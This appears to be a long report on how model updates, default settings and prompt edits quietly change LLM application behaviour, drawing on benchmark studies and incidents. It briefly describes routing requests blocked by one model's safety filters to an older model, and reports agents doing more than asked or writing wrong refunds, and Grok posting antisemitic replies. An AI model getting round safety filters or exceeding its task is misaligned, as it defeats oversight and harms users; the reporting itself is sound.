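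Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists several differences from Opus 5 that appear without any change to the developer's code. A request that doesn't specify an effort level now runs at medium, whereas Opus 5 ran it at high. The short notes that the model writes between tool calls used to arrive as ordinary text. They now arrive in "thinking blocks", the part of a response that holds the model's reasoning, and these blocks have empty text by default. An application that showed the notes to users as progress updates therefore stops showing them, without raising an error.

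| What the developer left unset | Earlier model | Later model | What the developer may notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Opus 5: high | Opus 5.5: medium | Different quality, speed and cost |
| Effort | Opus 5.5: medium | Fable 5.2: high | Different quality, speed and cost |
| Whether to think before answering | Sonnet 4.6: no | Sonnet 5: yes | Answers cut short if the length limit is tight |
| How to return notes between tool calls | Opus 5: as visible text | Opus 5.5: in thinking blocks, empty by default | Progress messages disappear |

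Opus 5.5 also rejects some settings that developers chose explicitly. A request that turns thinking off, which Opus 5 accepted at effort levels up to high, now returns an error, as does a request that forces the model to use a tool. Developers who chose these settings find out on the first test run, whereas those who set nothing get a normal response from a model working under different conditions.

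Specifying a setting explicitly doesn't fully prevent changes in behaviour, because the same value can have a different effect on a new model. At a given effort level, Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 did. For requests that omit effort, this counteracts the drop in the default from high to medium, and developers can only find out which effect is larger by testing on their own tasks. As a rough guide, Anthropic says Sonnet 5 at medium effort matches the intelligence of Sonnet 4.6 at high effort. In GPT-5.5, the "low" setting for image detail shrinks large images more than it did in earlier models.

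A model update can also change how much text fits within a length limit. Developers set these limits in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and Sonnet 5 divides the same text into about 30% more tokens than its predecessor did. A limit of 1,300 tokens now holds about as much text as 1,000 tokens did before. The model's thinking also counts towards the limit, so an answer that used to fit may stop mid-sentence.

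People who use a finished harness are even less likely to have chosen their settings. In March, Anthropic lowered the default effort level in Claude Code to medium. With Opus 4.7, it set the default to "xhigh", one step above high, for users who had never picked a level.

Some applications can switch models mid-conversation. Safety filters on Fable 5.2 block certain requests, and a developer can have Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 answer them instead. The substitute model doesn't receive Fable 5.2's earlier reasoning. The request succeeds, but the user gets an answer shaped by an older model's defaults.

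### When better obedience makes a product worse

In the worked example, both models complied with the prompt. A different kind of regression occurs when the old model did not quite comply and the product was better for it. The developer wrote an instruction that was too strong, too narrow or out of date, but kept it because the old model interpreted it loosely and the results looked good. When a new model follows the instruction more literally, the product gets worse.

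Anthropic's guide to Opus 4.8 explains how this can happen in code review. Many review prompts tell the model to report only serious problems, or not to nitpick. Earlier models followed these instructions loosely and reported minor bugs too. Opus 4.8 may investigate just as thoroughly and find the minor bugs, but leave them out of its report.

Suppose a program has ten bugs, four of them serious, and the prompt asks for serious bugs only. The old model finds six, including three serious ones, and reports all six. The new model finds nine, including all four serious ones, and reports only those four. Recall, the share of all the bugs that the model reports, falls from 60% to 40%, even though the new model found more bugs and reported more of the serious ones. Whether the product got worse depends on whether the team had come to rely on reports of minor bugs, which its prompt told the model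 to omit.

Anthropic says that a drop of this kind is likely "a harness effect, not a capability regression". Anthropic has an interest in that explanation, and it gives no figures for the internal evaluations it mentions. But developers can check it by asking the new model to report every bug, however small. Recall should recover if the explanation is right. If it doesn't, the model has become worse at finding bugs in their code.

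Emphatic instructions written for an older model can also change behaviour after an update. When older models used a tool too rarely, developers wrote in capitals that the model MUST use it. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, so they may use the tool when they don't need it. Similarly, Opus 5 already checks its work, so an instruction to double-check makes it check again, which adds cost without improving the result.

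Polite phrasing can also cause problems. A programmer who asks "can you suggest some changes" often wants the changes made, but current Claude models will sometimes only suggest them.

A model that follows instructions more closely can also start acting on instructions that everyone had forgotten. Coding agents read standing instructions from project files such as AGENTS.md and from "skills", which are files that explain how to do a particular kind of job. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to these files than its earlier models were, and that unclear or conflicting guidance in one of them may cause the agent to pause and stop work early. The file responsible may have been there for a year without doing any harm, so someone looking for the cause would probably start with the new model or the latest change to the prompt instead.

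These regressions are easier for the developer to trace than the loss of the visa reminder, because their cause is written in the prompt. A developer who reads the prompt as a stranger would, taking each line literally, may find an instruction whose literal meaning isn't what they intended.

Newer models can follow some kinds of instruction less closely, however. Fable 5.1 usually obeys a line that tells it to answer without thinking first. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 still thought at medium effort or above when given such a line. An application that relied on the line to keep responses within a small token limit can now use up the whole limit on thinking and return no answer.

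## How often do prompts get worse when the model is updated?

In nearly every model update that researchers have measured, some results got worse, even when the average score rose. The share that got worse varied widely with the task, the models and what the researchers counted as worse. In one small update, 2.3% of items went from right to wrong. After a move to a cheaper model, the code was slower for 80.5% of one set of programming problems. Most of these studies measured how well models meet requirements stated in the prompt. Only Yang and colleagues directly compared stated requirements with unstated ones.

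### Early measurements

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that passed their tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

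In their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour (what it does with a particular prompt), not a loss of capability (what it can do). Many people had taken the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The first version of the study had asked only about primes. Narayanan and Kapoor also tried non-primes and found that neither version of GPT-4 checked for divisors: the March version called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number non-prime.

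Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-primes, and the figures above come from that larger test. Even so, the March version's 84.0% doesn't show that it could test for primes, because a model that called every number prime except multiples of 2 and 5 would also score about 84% on numbers like these. Narayanan and Kapoor had left non-primes with small factors out of their test, so that shortcut would have failed on it.

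The programming result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better. The June version of GPT-4 wrapped its code in formatting marks, although the prompt asked for the code only. With the marks removed, 70% of its programs passed, compared with 52% in March. GPT-4 had become better at solving these problems but worse at following the requested format. An application that runs the output directly would still have broken, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that changed behaviour can harm users as much as lost capability.

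In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) studied one task, deciding whether an online comment or discussion is toxic. They tested four prompts on two datasets, using five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023. They compared each model with every newer one, which gave 80 comparisons across the prompts and datasets. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of these comparisons, and in 70.2% of the comparisons where it fell, it fell by more than 5%.

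The same update could lower accuracy with one prompt and raise it with another. Between the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy on general online comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a one-line instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt also contained two labelled examples. Developers who used the alias would have received this update without changing anything.

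Some of the instability may come from what the prompts left out. The one-line prompt doesn't define "toxic", so each model applies its own threshold. Across both datasets, that prompt lost accuracy in 75% of updates, compared with 55% for a prompt that explained the term and 45% for one with examples. The effect is easier to see in the general comments, because only 41 of the 1,000 were toxic. Labelling every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, higher than any model's score, so accuracy on that dataset mostly reflects how readily a model labels comments toxic.

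### How a better average hides losses

An average score shows only the difference between gains and losses. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, give the example of a two-point gain made up of 100 items that improved and 80 that got worse. With 1,000 test items, the results could look like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 520 | 80 | 600 |
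| Old model wrong | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The score rises from 60% to 62%, but 80 requests that used to work now fail. A developer who sees only the two scores would probably approve the update. If the 80 failures include most of the questions about visas, customers who ask about visas get a much worse product.

Each of the 80 items is a negative flip, meaning that the old model got it right and the new one gets it wrong. Researchers report the rate of negative flips in two ways, which are easy to confuse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides the number of flips by the number of items the old model got right, which here gives 80 out of 600, or 13.3%. Other studies divide by the total number of items, which gives 8%.

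Real updates show the same pattern. On the medical licensing questions that Chen and colleagues used, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Ma and colleagues found that 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the cases where an update raised overall accuracy, at least one previously correct prediction became wrong.

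Sheng and Lu studied five updates to small open-weight models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 points, but on a set of 164 short programming tasks, each new model failed 10 to 17 that its predecessor had solved.

It is hard to predict which items will flip, even from how unsure the old model was about each one. Sheng and Lu found that this uncertainty was a fairly good guide for multiple-choice questions, but little better than chance on those short programming tasks. In the toxicity study, 63.8% of the regressions involved text that the model had labelled the same way in all 20 repeated runs. A developer who rechecks only the borderline cases after an update will therefore miss many of the regressions.

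### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6

A language model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so a single difference between two versions' answers may be due to chance. Xu and Wu therefore repeated every question many times.

They tested three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, between July 30 and August 13, 2026. The 900 test items were 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH hard, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which contain precise instructions that a program can check. They changed only the model's name between runs and kept reasoning effort at medium.

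The analysis had four steps:

1. They gave each item to each model 50 times. The item's score was the share of correct answers.
2. They compared the two models' scores on each item with a Fisher exact test. Suppose the old model is right 40 times out of 50 and the new one 25 times. The test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good at the item, which here is below 1%.
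3. They corrected for running so many tests. With 500 items that had not changed, a 5% cut-off could flag up to 25 by chance. False-discovery control makes the cut-off stricter, so that on average no more than about 5% of the flagged items are false alarms.
4. They ignored small changes. An item counted as reliably better or worse only if its score also moved by at least 20 percentage points, or 10 answers out of 50.

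They then checked the whole procedure on data with no real change. For each item, they pooled the 100 answers from two models, split them at random into two groups of 50, and repeated the analysis. They did this 1,000 times. For every benchmark and update, at least 95% of these shuffled runs flagged no items, so chance is unlikely to explain the results below.

| Update | Benchmark | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
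|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Instruction following | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Instruction following | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contains both gains and losses. The mathematics score rose by 7.3 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 solved 6 problems out of 100 much less reliably. Updating directly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol also produced both gains and losses. On instruction following, the average fell by only 2.0 points, while 13.3% of prompts got reliably worse and 10.7% got reliably better.

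GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on instruction following under IFBench's strict scoring, but only 0.04 points below it under loose scoring. Loose scoring checks each answer again after cleaning up its surface formatting. Out of 15,000 answers from each model, the number that failed under both kinds of scoring barely changed, from 4,528 to 4,534, while the number that failed only because of formatting rose from 771 to 1,352.

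Something similar happened to GPT-4's programs in 2023. Which score matters depends on the application. A person may not notice the difference, but a program that expects an exact format may reject the answer, so the strict score is the one that matters to its developer.

Xu and Wu's percentages are probably too high for routine work. They picked benchmarks with many items that the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, because an item that every model always gets right can't show a change. In a trial of MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge benchmark, only 2 of 30 items gave such mixed results. Applications with easier tasks may see fewer changes. The study also covers only one company's models.

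Xu and Wu's repeated runs also show that the single-run figures in other studies can be rough. When they kept only one random answer per item and model, they saw 175 flips from right to wrong across all the comparisons. Only 87 of these were reliable regressions, and this method missed another 115.

### Code, office work and grading

Most code benchmarks check only whether a program works. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) also checks code quality and speed. Each model wrote ten Python programs per task, for 164 algorithm problems (HumanEval+) and 1,140 tasks that use common software libraries (BigCodeBench). The first two rows below give changes in percentage points, and the last two give shares of tasks.

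| | GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, algorithms | GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, libraries | GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini, algorithms | GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini, libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 4.2 better | 12.2 worse | 3.5 better | 11.4 better |
| Missing imports or declarations | 10.7 worse | 51.6 worse | 10.6 better | 28.3 better |
| Tasks with slower code | 0% | 20.0% | 80.5% | 15.4% |
| Tasks with faster code | 65.2% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 21.1% |

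An import is a line of code that loads a library, and a program usually crashes if an import it needs is missing. GPT-4o's missing imports may therefore explain part of its drop in correctness. They are easy to repair, so the result is better evidence of whether the code runs as delivered than of programming ability.

After the move to GPT-4o mini, a cheaper version of GPT-4o, slightly more of the programs written for the algorithm problems were correct, but the code ran significantly slower on 80.5% of those problems. A team that tested only correctness would have seen an improvement and missed the slowdown. Speed is plausibly an unstated requirement here, but Abbassi and colleagues did not test whether asking for fast code would have prevented the slowdown.

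For agents, the most detailed comparison is Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, published in July 2026. It covers 711 workflows in six business areas, such as airline support and bank personnel work. Each agent tried each workflow five times and succeeded only if the database's final state exactly matched one that experts had written.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Sol compared with GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Terra compared with GPT-5.5 |
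|---|---|---|
| Medium | −3.7 points | −8.7 points |
| Extra high | −4.0 points | −6.7 points |

Sol and Terra are two models in the GPT-5.6 family. On public agent benchmarks, Sol beat GPT-5.5 in seven of eight cases. Drops like these are also unusual, since all eleven other upgrades that Toloka tested on the same workflows improved results, including a 3.0-point gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

Toloka then reviewed every case in which one model succeeded at least four times out of five and the other at most once. It found 123 such regressions and 30 such improvements. The regressions involved 87 workflows, or about 12% of the total. In roughly a third of the regressions, the agent did more than the task needed, such as opening an extra ticket after correctly updating a customer's contact details. In about a quarter, it wrote a wrong value, such as paying a refund of $697 after correctly working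 out that it should be $662. Only three or four cases occurred because the agent failed to find the information it needed.

Some of these failures may come from gaps in the instructions. Toloka used a Claude model to review the 153 cases, and it flagged the grading as doubtful in 71, mostly because a policy could reasonably be read another way. But it attributed only 4 of the 123 regressions to ambiguous task text. The agents usually had a clear enough task and still did something extra or wrote the wrong thing.

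Toloka publishes its own model ranking, so it has an interest in showing that public benchmarks miss important problems. It tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, and acknowledges that changes to OpenAI's serving software between those dates could have affected the results.

Updates also affect models that grade other models' work. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked models to grade a passage's relevance to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones. They used two fixed prompts, one that asks for a grade directly and one that has the model check the passage against a list of questions.

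On one of the two datasets, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini reduced exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% when the prompt asked for a grade directly. With the list of questions, agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. Across both datasets, 28.0% of all grades from the direct prompt were negative flips, nearly half of the grades that GPT-4o mini had got right.

Fewer grades went from right to wrong after smaller updates. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% did with the direct prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, but still got 5.7% of the grades wrong that version 3.1 had got right. If a team uses such a model as a validator and updates it, an application that hasn't changed can appear to get better or worse.

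Developers can't always tell when these changes happened by looking for a new model name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same alias, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

### Do unstated requirements get worse more often?

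Yang and colleagues tested how often prompts get worse after a model update, using the same requirements and prompts they had used to measure what models do when a prompt leaves out a requirement. They compared three snapshots of GPT-4o (from May, August and November 2024) and three 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama (3, 3.1 and 3.3). The GPT-4o snapshots represented unannounced updates behind an alias, and the Llama versions represented deliberate migrations.

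In most cases, the new model met a requirement about as often as the old one or more often, but in 22.9% of cases it did worse. When the prompt left a requirement out, compliance dropped by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements.

GPT-4o's 48% drop in skimmable output came from one of the quiet updates, between the May and August snapshots. The same update made the model 14% less likely to mention customer support information.

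The 5.9% figure is more reliable than the 22.9% figure. Each task has only 100 test inputs and answers vary from run to run, so chance could easily produce a drop of a few points but would rarely produce one of more than 20.

The 5.9% figure may be too low for a developer who relies on a model's defaults, because it appears to include requirements that the old model never met, and a new model can't lose those. At that rate, an application with 50 unstated requirements would have about three large losses per update, though the actual number would depend heavily on the requirements and the models.

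In the repeat with health advice and lesson planning, large losses were rarer, at 4.3% for unstated requirements and 2.3% for stated ones, but the ratio between the two was similar. Yang and colleagues also report that their findings hold for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer reasoning model. That supports their results on what models guess, but testing one version can't show what happens in an update.

There appears to be no independent replication on newer models. The studies of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are more recent, and Xu and Wu's statistics are stronger, but neither study varies whether the prompt states a requirement. IFBench, for example, consists entirely of stated instructions. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 13.3% of its prompts got reliably worse, so models can become worse at following a requirement after an update even when the prompt states it. The results don't show whether more prompts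 would have got worse if they had left the requirements out.

The gap could be larger or smaller today. Models that follow instructions more closely should be more likely to keep meeting stated requirements after an update, which would widen the gap. If successive models also became better at guessing what developers want, the gap would shrink. To find out, someone would need to test the same requirements, stated and unstated, on two consecutive current models, with enough repeated runs to separate real changes from chance.

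## What happens when the prompt changes and the model does not?

Editing one instruction in a prompt can change behaviour that the instruction doesn't cover. In the main experiments by Yang and colleagues, how often a model met an unstated requirement depended on the other instructions in the prompt. The rate had a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. A developer who pins a model snapshot can therefore still lose the visa reminder by changing an unrelated line.

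### How one instruction affects another

A language model produces each word based on the whole prompt, so a line about length or tone can affect everything in the answer. In ordinary software, by contrast, changing the font doesn't change the price of an order unless somebody wrote code that connects the two.

One likely reason for side effects is that every instruction is evidence about the kind of answer the developer wants. Suppose the trip advisor's developer adds "Our users read this on their phones, so keep it light." Light travel writing for phones seldom discusses entry rules, so the visa reminder may disappear. A new line about vaccinations could make the reminder more likely, because texts that cover vaccinations often cover visas too.

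OpenAI's guide to GPT-5 reports that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, found that GPT-5 sometimes stopped to ask the user before acting. When Cursor added details about the product to its prompt, such as users' ability to reject any edit, the model worked for longer without interruption, as Cursor wanted. Cursor also told the model directly to make changes proactively, so the product details may explain only part of the improvement.

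Instructions also compete with each other. A 150-word itinerary has little room for a visa reminder, and models tend to neglect more instructions as the list gets longer. Yang and colleagues found that in about one in nine pairs of requirements, stating one reduced compliance with the other by more than 5%. Compliance fell by as much as 41.1% when the prompt also asked for an explanation a beginner could follow.

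Yang and colleagues measured these effects without testing what causes them, so both explanations are still hypotheses.

### How much defaults vary between prompts

For each requirement, Yang and colleagues compared the ten prompts that omitted it but differed in their other instructions. If a model met a requirement 70% of the time on average, a standard deviation of 8.9 points would put most prompts between about 61% and 79%.

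Some of the variation came from conflicts between requirements, so the researchers removed every requirement that conflicted with another and repeated the calculation. The standard deviation fell to 0.8 points for stated requirements but was still 7.9 for unstated ones (the paper's appendix gives 7.1). Conflicts therefore explain most of the instability of stated requirements but little of that of unstated ones. For example, whether the trip advisor included safety guidelines for solo travellers varied widely between prompts that didn't ask for them, even though that requirement conflicted with no other.

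The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Models meet stated, conflict-free requirements almost every time, which leaves little room for variation. Answers also differ from run to run, and with 100 test inputs, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points, but that isn't enough to explain one of 8.9.

The effect of a single edit would usually be smaller than these figures, because the prompts in each comparison differed in one to nine of their ten instructions. But a working prompt can easily change that much over a year of edits.

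### Grok in July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it replies to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a code update from the night before, which had accidentally added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt. The instructions were active for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. According to xAI, the underlying language model was not the cause.

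To find out which instructions were responsible, xAI ran ablations, which means removing parts of a prompt and checking how the behaviour changes. It identified three lines:

- one told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct";
- one told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply;
- one told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging.

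None of these lines mentions Jews, Hitler or extremism. Matching the tone of a post about football is harmless, but in a thread full of hate speech the same instruction calls for more hate speech unless something else prevents it. The lines contained no exception for such threads, and xAI found that they led Grok to reinforce whatever views users had already expressed and to ignore its "core values" in order to be engaging.

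xAI's account gives no figures from its ablations, and a second prompt change makes the cause harder to establish from outside. At about the same time, xAI had deliberately edited Grok's published system prompt. As Fortune (2025) reported, the new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. xAI's explanation doesn't list those lines among the causes. An accident with old code is also a less embarrassing explanation than a deliberate edit, so xAI had some interest in preferring it.

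A week later, xAI edited the prompt of the next model, Grok 4, which had been answering questions about its own opinions by searching for Musk's. Willison (2025) records the new instruction, which required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The old prompt had left open where Grok's opinions should come from, and the new model had used a source xAI didn't want.

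### Claude Code in April 2026

Anthropic's account of the problems with Claude Code confirms that a prompt edit contributed, alongside a changed setting and a bug. The dates help to separate the three:

| Change | Type | In effect in 2026 | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered | Setting | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared on every turn | Bug | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
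| Word limits added to the system prompt | Prompt edit | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, so the prompt edit can't explain most of them. It was in effect for only four days.

The limits on text between tool calls and in final answers didn't mention code, but Anthropic found that, combined with other prompt changes, they made the code worse. In Anthropic's ablations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A possible explanation is that the model used the text between tool calls to work through problems, so limiting the text made it worse at solving them. This would fit with Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems.

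Anthropic had written the line while preparing Claude Code for Opus 4.7, which is wordier than its predecessor, but the line also reached two older models. Anthropic has since added guidance to its CLAUDE.md file, which contains standing instructions for Claude Code, to restrict such edits to the model they are meant for. It also now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

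Evidence from users shows the decline more clearly than its causes. Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files found that Claude had shifted from researching first to editing first (described in InfoQ, 2026). Lower effort or lost reasoning could produce that pattern as easily as a word limit could.

### How prompts grow

Both incidents became known because many people were watching. Most prompt edits attract no such attention, and developers often leave little record of them. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), the first large study of these edits, examined 1,262 changed prompts from 243 open-source Python projects, with histories up to August 2024.

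Developers added to their prompts (30.1% of all changes) more often than they removed from them (8.8%). They edited the detailed instructions and constraints most often, and changed the statement of the basic task only twice in the whole dataset. This fits a pattern of adding a correction whenever something goes wrong.

Only 21.9% of developers' messages describing their edits mentioned the prompt, and most of those were as vague as "Tweak prompts". Of the 62 that gave details, three concerned a change of technology, such as adjusting a prompt for GPT-4 Turbo. Someone who inherits such a prompt usually can't tell which lines were written to correct a model that the application no longer uses.

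Some edits contradicted the rest of the prompt. In one project, a developer reduced the number of lines of code to write in each chunk from 400 to 150, but left "Generate the next 400 lines" at the end of the prompt. Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 such inconsistencies. They used a language model to find candidates and checked only those by hand, so they may have missed some.

The researchers also tried to check whether edits had the intended effect. Of 101 projects with documented prompt changes, only seven had test cases or example inputs that the researchers could run. The output changed as intended in four, didn't change in two, and changed in a way the developer hadn't intended in one. Seven projects are far too few to estimate how often edits go wrong, but the lack of runnable tests or inputs in the other 94 shows that edits could rarely be checked.

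### Instruction files for coding agents

Much of the prompt for a coding agent now sits in project files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had at least one of the two files in their main folder. Among the 89 most popular, 59.6% did. The median length of the instructions, among projects that had them, was 818 words, and a tenth of those projects had more than 3,000.

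These files change often. Zarzycki found that 81.8% of projects had edited their instructions since creating them. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports less editing, with 40.4% of files having only one recorded modification. But that study took its histories from a dataset of pull requests (proposed code changes) submitted by AI agents, so it would miss edits made in other ways. Zarzycki used the files' own histories, so that figure is the better guide to how often projects revise their instructions.

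The files also mostly grow. Shanto and colleagues counted 4,297 section headings added and 1,099 removed, a ratio of about four to one. Tafreshipour and colleagues had found almost the same ratio for detailed instructions in application prompts, although they counted edits instead of headings. An earlier study summarised in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) also found frequent, small additions.

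Developers need to know why someone added an instruction before they can safely delete it, and these files seldom include the reason. In Zarzycki's sample, 74.0% of instructions had no stated reason, and only 10.8% of projects cited an incident or other evidence for any of their instructions. Sometimes no person chose the wording. About one project in six had instructions with traces of a command that makes the agent draft the file itself, and nearly a quarter of all recorded edits to these files showed signs of AI tools.

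A developer can also change the prompt without editing anything, by switching to an agent that reads a different instruction file. In Dawarich, an open-source location tracker, AGENTS.md specifies Prettier for checking JavaScript formatting, whereas CLAUDE.md requires Biome. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of matching sections from projects with several instruction files and found that 16.1% gave guidance that could lead agents to behave differently. None of the pairs was flatly contradictory, and half covered different parts of a project, so some of the differences were probably deliberate. Many projects avoid the problem by making one file point to the other. Of the 2,388 projects with both files in Zarzycki's census, only 598 kept separate content in each.

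Studies have found different overall effects of adding such a file on an agent's work. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* mentions an experiment in which AGENTS.md files were associated with shorter running times and less output. But *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites a study from ETH Zurich in which instruction files tended to reduce task success and raised costs by over 20%. Zarzycki cites a third study, in which random rules helped agents as much as carefully chosen ones. If that result holds up, part of an instruction's effect depends little on its content.

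### Auditing old instructions

OpenAI's GPT-5 guide calls many prompts "living documents" that different people constantly update, and recommends reviewing them for contradictions. Its example is a prompt for a clinic's scheduling assistant. One line forbids booking without the patient's recorded consent, while another tells the assistant to assign urgent cases a slot without contacting the patient. OpenAI says such conflicts can harm GPT-5 more than other models, because it spends reasoning trying to reconcile them instead of picking one instruction at random. Several early users found contradictions in their prompts and got better results after removing them.

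OpenAI "strongly" recommends auditing every skill and instruction file that GPT-6 Astra can read, because the model is more sensitive to them. To help trace problems, it also suggests a standing instruction that the model name the file and quote the line responsible when a skill makes it pause or leave work unfinished.

That helps when the agent visibly stops. It is less useful when a prompt line about tone causes the agent to leave out a visa reminder, because the agent still finishes the job and nothing prompts it to report a problem. To find such a side effect, a developer has to compare outputs with and without the line, as xAI and Anthropic did, and know which missing behaviour to look for.

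## What do gaps in the instructions do to agents that act?

An agent may act on a bad guess before anyone has seen it, whereas a person can read and ignore a bad guess from a model that only writes text. Suppose the trip advisor's developer drops the ban on bookings and gives the agent tools to make them. A customer asks for a week in Lisbon in July for about $2,000, but doesn't give exact dates or say whether the tickets must be refundable.

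The agent books a cheap flight that lands on a Tuesday, a hotel from that night and museum tickets for Wednesday. If the customer can't leave before Thursday, a single guess about the dates has made all three bookings wrong, and the flight may be non-refundable. The customer sees only a confirmation at the end, and may not realise in time that the agent chose the dates.

### How guesses multiply

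Suppose a task contains ten unstated choices and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten right is then 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 90% per choice, it is about 35%.

| Chance of getting each choice right | All 10 choices right | All 20 choices right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |

A small shift in a model's defaults can therefore do a lot of damage. If an update lowered the rate from 95% to 90%, a developer testing each choice separately would see a five-point drop, but the share of customers who got a fully correct trip would fall by 25 points.

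Real choices are rarely independent. An agent that mistakes a family for a couple will probably get the room, the seats and the tours wrong together. If each choice is still right 95% of the time but mistakes cluster, more than 60% of trips will be fully right, but the bad trips will contain more mistakes. An early mistake can also spoil later choices, as the Tuesday flight did. The 60% figure still holds in that case if 95% is the chance of getting each choice right when all the earlier ones were right.

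*Multi-step SWE* (2026) measures a similar effect in coding agents that must build on their own earlier code. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested, passed 56.8% of the steps but solved only 18.5% of the tasks. These failures don't necessarily come from unstated choices, but they show that a model can pass most steps and still fail most tasks.

### Simple requests with hidden requirements

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents meet requirements that users expect but don't state. It uses 205 scenarios built around the actions available on an iPhone, with a language model simulating the phone.

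In one scenario, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can each wear one and listen to a podcast. Connecting the AirPods satisfies the literal request, but mono audio is off, so each person would hear only one stereo channel. The phone's sound balance is also set far to the right, so one of them would hear very little. The agent needs to check the audio settings, turn on mono audio, centre the balance and restart the podcast, because switching to mono pauses it. In the run that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter reproduce, the agent did all of this in eight steps.

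An agent passed a scenario only if it met every requirement. The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3%. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the result does not measure how often agents fail at everyday requests. The agents could not ask the user questions. In many failures, the agent acted without first checking the calendar, the connected devices or the current settings.

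GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5% and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%, so scores didn't rise steadily from one model to the next. A developer who moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 could have got an agent that was much worse at the things the prompt didn't mention.

### Removing information from long tasks

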